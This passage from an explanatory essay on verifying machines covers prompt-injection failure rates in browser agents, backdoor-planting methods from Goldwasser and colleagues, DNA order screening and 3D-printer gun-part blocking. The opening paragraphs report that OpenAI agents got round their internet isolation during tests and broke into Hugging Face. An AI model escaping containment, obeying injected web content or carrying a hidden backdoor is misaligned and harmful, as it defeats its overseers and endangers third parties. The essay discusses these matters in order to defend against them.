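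A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in the first benchmark. If attempts had been independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, almost twice the rate measured for 15 attempts. Success probably depends a great deal on the situation, so every attempt fails in some situations, while others are easy to attack. So if a web page misleads one agent in a population of identical agents, it may well mislead most of the others that read it.

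The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but an agent that fails in 2% of such scenarios would still pass 129 independent ones about 7% of the time. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though further progress on specific cases can be expected. An agent therefore still needs the permission limits described in the previous section, however low its measured failure rate is.

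OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both that report and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describe the agents as OpenAI's own, which suggests that their weights would have passed an integrity check.

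### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A signer who has to rely on tests to approve learned weights may also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Whoever trains a model can plant one, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide it so well that no efficient test can find it.

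Their first construction uses a digital signature. Imagine a model f that looks at pictures of newly built machines and classifies each as sound or faulty. A dishonest trainer divides every input x into two parts. The main part, m, contains almost all of the picture, and t consists of small details that hardly affect how it looks. The trainer then supplies a different model, g:

g(x) = the trainer's chosen answer, if Verify(public key, m, t) is true;

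g(x) = f(x), otherwise.

The trainer holds the private key, so they can sign any picture and hide the signature in t. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but g gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find a new input on which f and g differ, so running millions of test pictures would not help. Someone who caught the trainer using the backdoor once could reuse that picture, but its signature would not help them sign another.

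An inspector who can read the model's code may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which stays hidden even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to models that learn from random features, where the trainer chooses many random functions of the input and the model then learns how much weight to give each one. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the functions from a slightly distorted distribution. The distortion creates the backdoor, and nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently distinguish these functions from ones drawn honestly.

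| | Signature construction | Random-feature construction |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Certain models that learn from random features |
| What the tester may do | Run the model on chosen inputs | Also read the weights and training data |
| What the trainer controls | The finished model | Only the random choices made in training |
| Main assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Nobody can efficiently solve certain problems that cryptographers believe to be hard |

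Both results also assume that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. No method can therefore catch all of them, though some may be less well hidden.

Many attackers can't choose how a model is trained and can only slip bad examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted this way lack cryptographic protection. It also cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues about removing backdoors without detecting them first. That approach is promising for signers, because they need a model to be safe more than they need to know whether it had a backdoor.

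The random-feature construction depends on the trainer's control over the random choices. As a precaution, the signer could supply the random numbers and have somebody else repeat the training to confirm that the trainer used them. This would defeat that particular construction, but it requires reproducible training and means training the model twice. Like repeating an agent's logged changes, it would not help against poisoned data.

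A signature on the finished weights cannot reveal a backdoor that was there before signing, just as the signature on SolarWinds' product did not reveal the code that attackers had inserted. If a model has a dangerous job, it is safest to assume that it may have a backdoor that the tests missed. In the example above, a separate measurement of each new machine would limit what the trainer could gain from a false verdict of "sound".

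### Approved lists and forbidden lists

A signature check is a list of approved designs, often with only one entry. The alternative is to list forbidden designs and allow everything else, as most virus scanners do.

| | Approved list | Forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to an unknown design | The machine refuses it | The machine accepts it |
| How the machine compares designs | Exactly, with a hash or signature | By similarity, if the list is to catch variants |
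| Typical mistake | Refusing something new and harmless | Accepting something new and harmful |
| Who has to keep up | The signer, with useful new designs | The keeper of the list, with dangerous new designs |
| Where it works best | Machines that make only a few designs | Machines that make whatever customers want |

An approved list avoids part of Cohen's problem. In 1983 Cohen tested a virus on a Unix computer with the administrators' permission. In each of five attacks, the virus gained full control in less than an hour without exploiting a software flaw. A signature check would have blocked the infected programs because their code had changed, and nobody would have had to work out whether the changes were a virus.

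A forbidden list can catch only what somebody has already identified, or something close to it. Cohen noted that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but that no detector can catch every virus. Later researchers found that the first claim is not always true, because in theory some viruses that rewrite themselves cannot be detected without error, even by someone who has a sample.

Despite these weaknesses, a machine that makes things to order has almost no alternative to a forbidden list. Two existing kinds of machine show how these lists work in practice.

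### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a company that will manufacture it. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, so many companies screen their orders. A computer compares each sequence with a database of hazards, and staff look into any match and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. The companies cannot use a list of approved sequences, because most research customers want sequences that nobody has made before.

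Screening raises privacy problems for both the customer and the keeper of the hazard database. Customers may not want to reveal their sequences, which can be trade secrets. The database is sensitive because it lists sequences that could be used to cause harm. Even if the keeper published only hashes of those sequences, anyone could hash sequences from public collections and see which ones matched.

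Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, present a free system called SecureDNA that addresses both problems. Ronald Rivest, who invented the all-or-nothing transform, is one of its designers. It uses multi-party oblivious hashing, in which several servers jointly compute a hash without seeing what they are hashing. In outline, such a protocol can work like this:

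1. The DNA company's computer splits the order into fragments and converts each fragment x into a number H(x).
2. The computer picks a random number r and sends H(x)ʳ to the key servers. The random number hides the fragment from them.
3. Each key server holds one share of a secret key k. Together they return H(x)ʳᵏ, although no single server knows k.
4. The company's computer removes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ.
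5. It sends this value to the database, which stores the hazards in the same form and reports any match.

The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to work backwards from H(x)ᵏ to k. The database receives values that it cannot read without the key. Outsiders cannot test guesses on their own, since every guess needs the key servers' help, and the servers can limit how many requests they answer.

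Baum and colleagues say that the system is fast and has a negligible rate of false alarms. The cryptography protects the comparison but does not determine what belongs in the database. If a hazard is missing from the database, the protocol will correctly report no match for it.

The security of the whole system also depends on how the computers identify each other, how operators manage keys, and whether the software follows the design. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) examines these questions and draws on formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking how a protocol behaves under attack. SecureDNA publishes its source code, which makes such outside analysis much easier.

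A 2024 US federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen their orders. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. Rules tied to funding cover only part of the market, because providers that don't screen can still sell to customers without federal funding.

### Printers that look for gun parts

Several US states took up similar controls for 3D printers in 2026. Printers resemble replicators more than DNA companies do, because people keep them at home and some can make many of their own parts.

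New York's 2026–27 budget will require printers sold in the state to compare each design with a database of known firearm parts and refuse any that are too similar, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. A panel of experts will recommend how the detection should work. The requirement is due to take effect in 2029, but the state can postpone it if the panel finds that the technology is not ready.

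California's Assembly passed a related bill, AB 2047, by 58 votes to 19, and the state Senate was considering it in June 2026. 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly* says that a state agency would publish performance standards for detection software by 1 January 2028. Manufacturers would have until 1 March 2029 to submit an attestation for each model, according to the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Here an attestation is a statement by the manufacturer, not a signed report from the printer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) says that shops could sell only printers that have the blocking technology and appear on the state's list.

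The California bill combines a list of approved printers with a list of things they may not print. Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* describes the state-run list of printers as the bill's main difference from those proposed in Washington and New York.

3D Printing Industry gives a practical reason for putting the check in the printer. People can easily copy, change and share design files, and enforcement after someone has made a weapon comes too late. But the detectors mainly recognise known files and their common variants. Telling from a shape what someone will use it for is much harder, since a small metal or plastic part may fit many different products.

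Even a low rate of false alarms could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose people print a million different designs a day, ten of them are firearm parts, and the software catches nine of those ten. If it also blocks one harmless design in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. A DNA company can have an employee review a suspicious order, but a home printer would have to send the design to someone else for review.

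The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, says in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) that the amended bill still fails to address the risks to privacy, free speech and consumer rights. It also considers the requirement impossible to implement and calls the practice the requirement targets rare and already illegal.

A second dispute concerns who controls the printer. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly disable the blocking software. EFF argues that this would effectively criminalise open-source firmware, which many owners install in place of the manufacturer's, and reduce consumer choice. The earlier problem of a check on a machine that somebody else owns arises here too. California would use criminal law to discourage owners from removing the check, which may work on people who want to obey the law but not on someone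 already making illegal weapons.

EFF's objections are strongest against a list of forbidden designs on a general-purpose machine, where the state has to restrict every owner in order to catch a few. A replicator's copying system has only one approved design, so a signature check on it needs no database of dangerous shapes and produces no false alarms as long as the description is intact.

The designer of a replicator that also makes products to order would have to decide separately which products to allow. Forbidding only the products on a list would give users more freedom, but a product that isn't on the list could be a part for a machine without a verifier. The designer could let users choose freely among simple, harmless materials and shapes, and require individual approval for motors, processors and anything else that could help to build another replicator.
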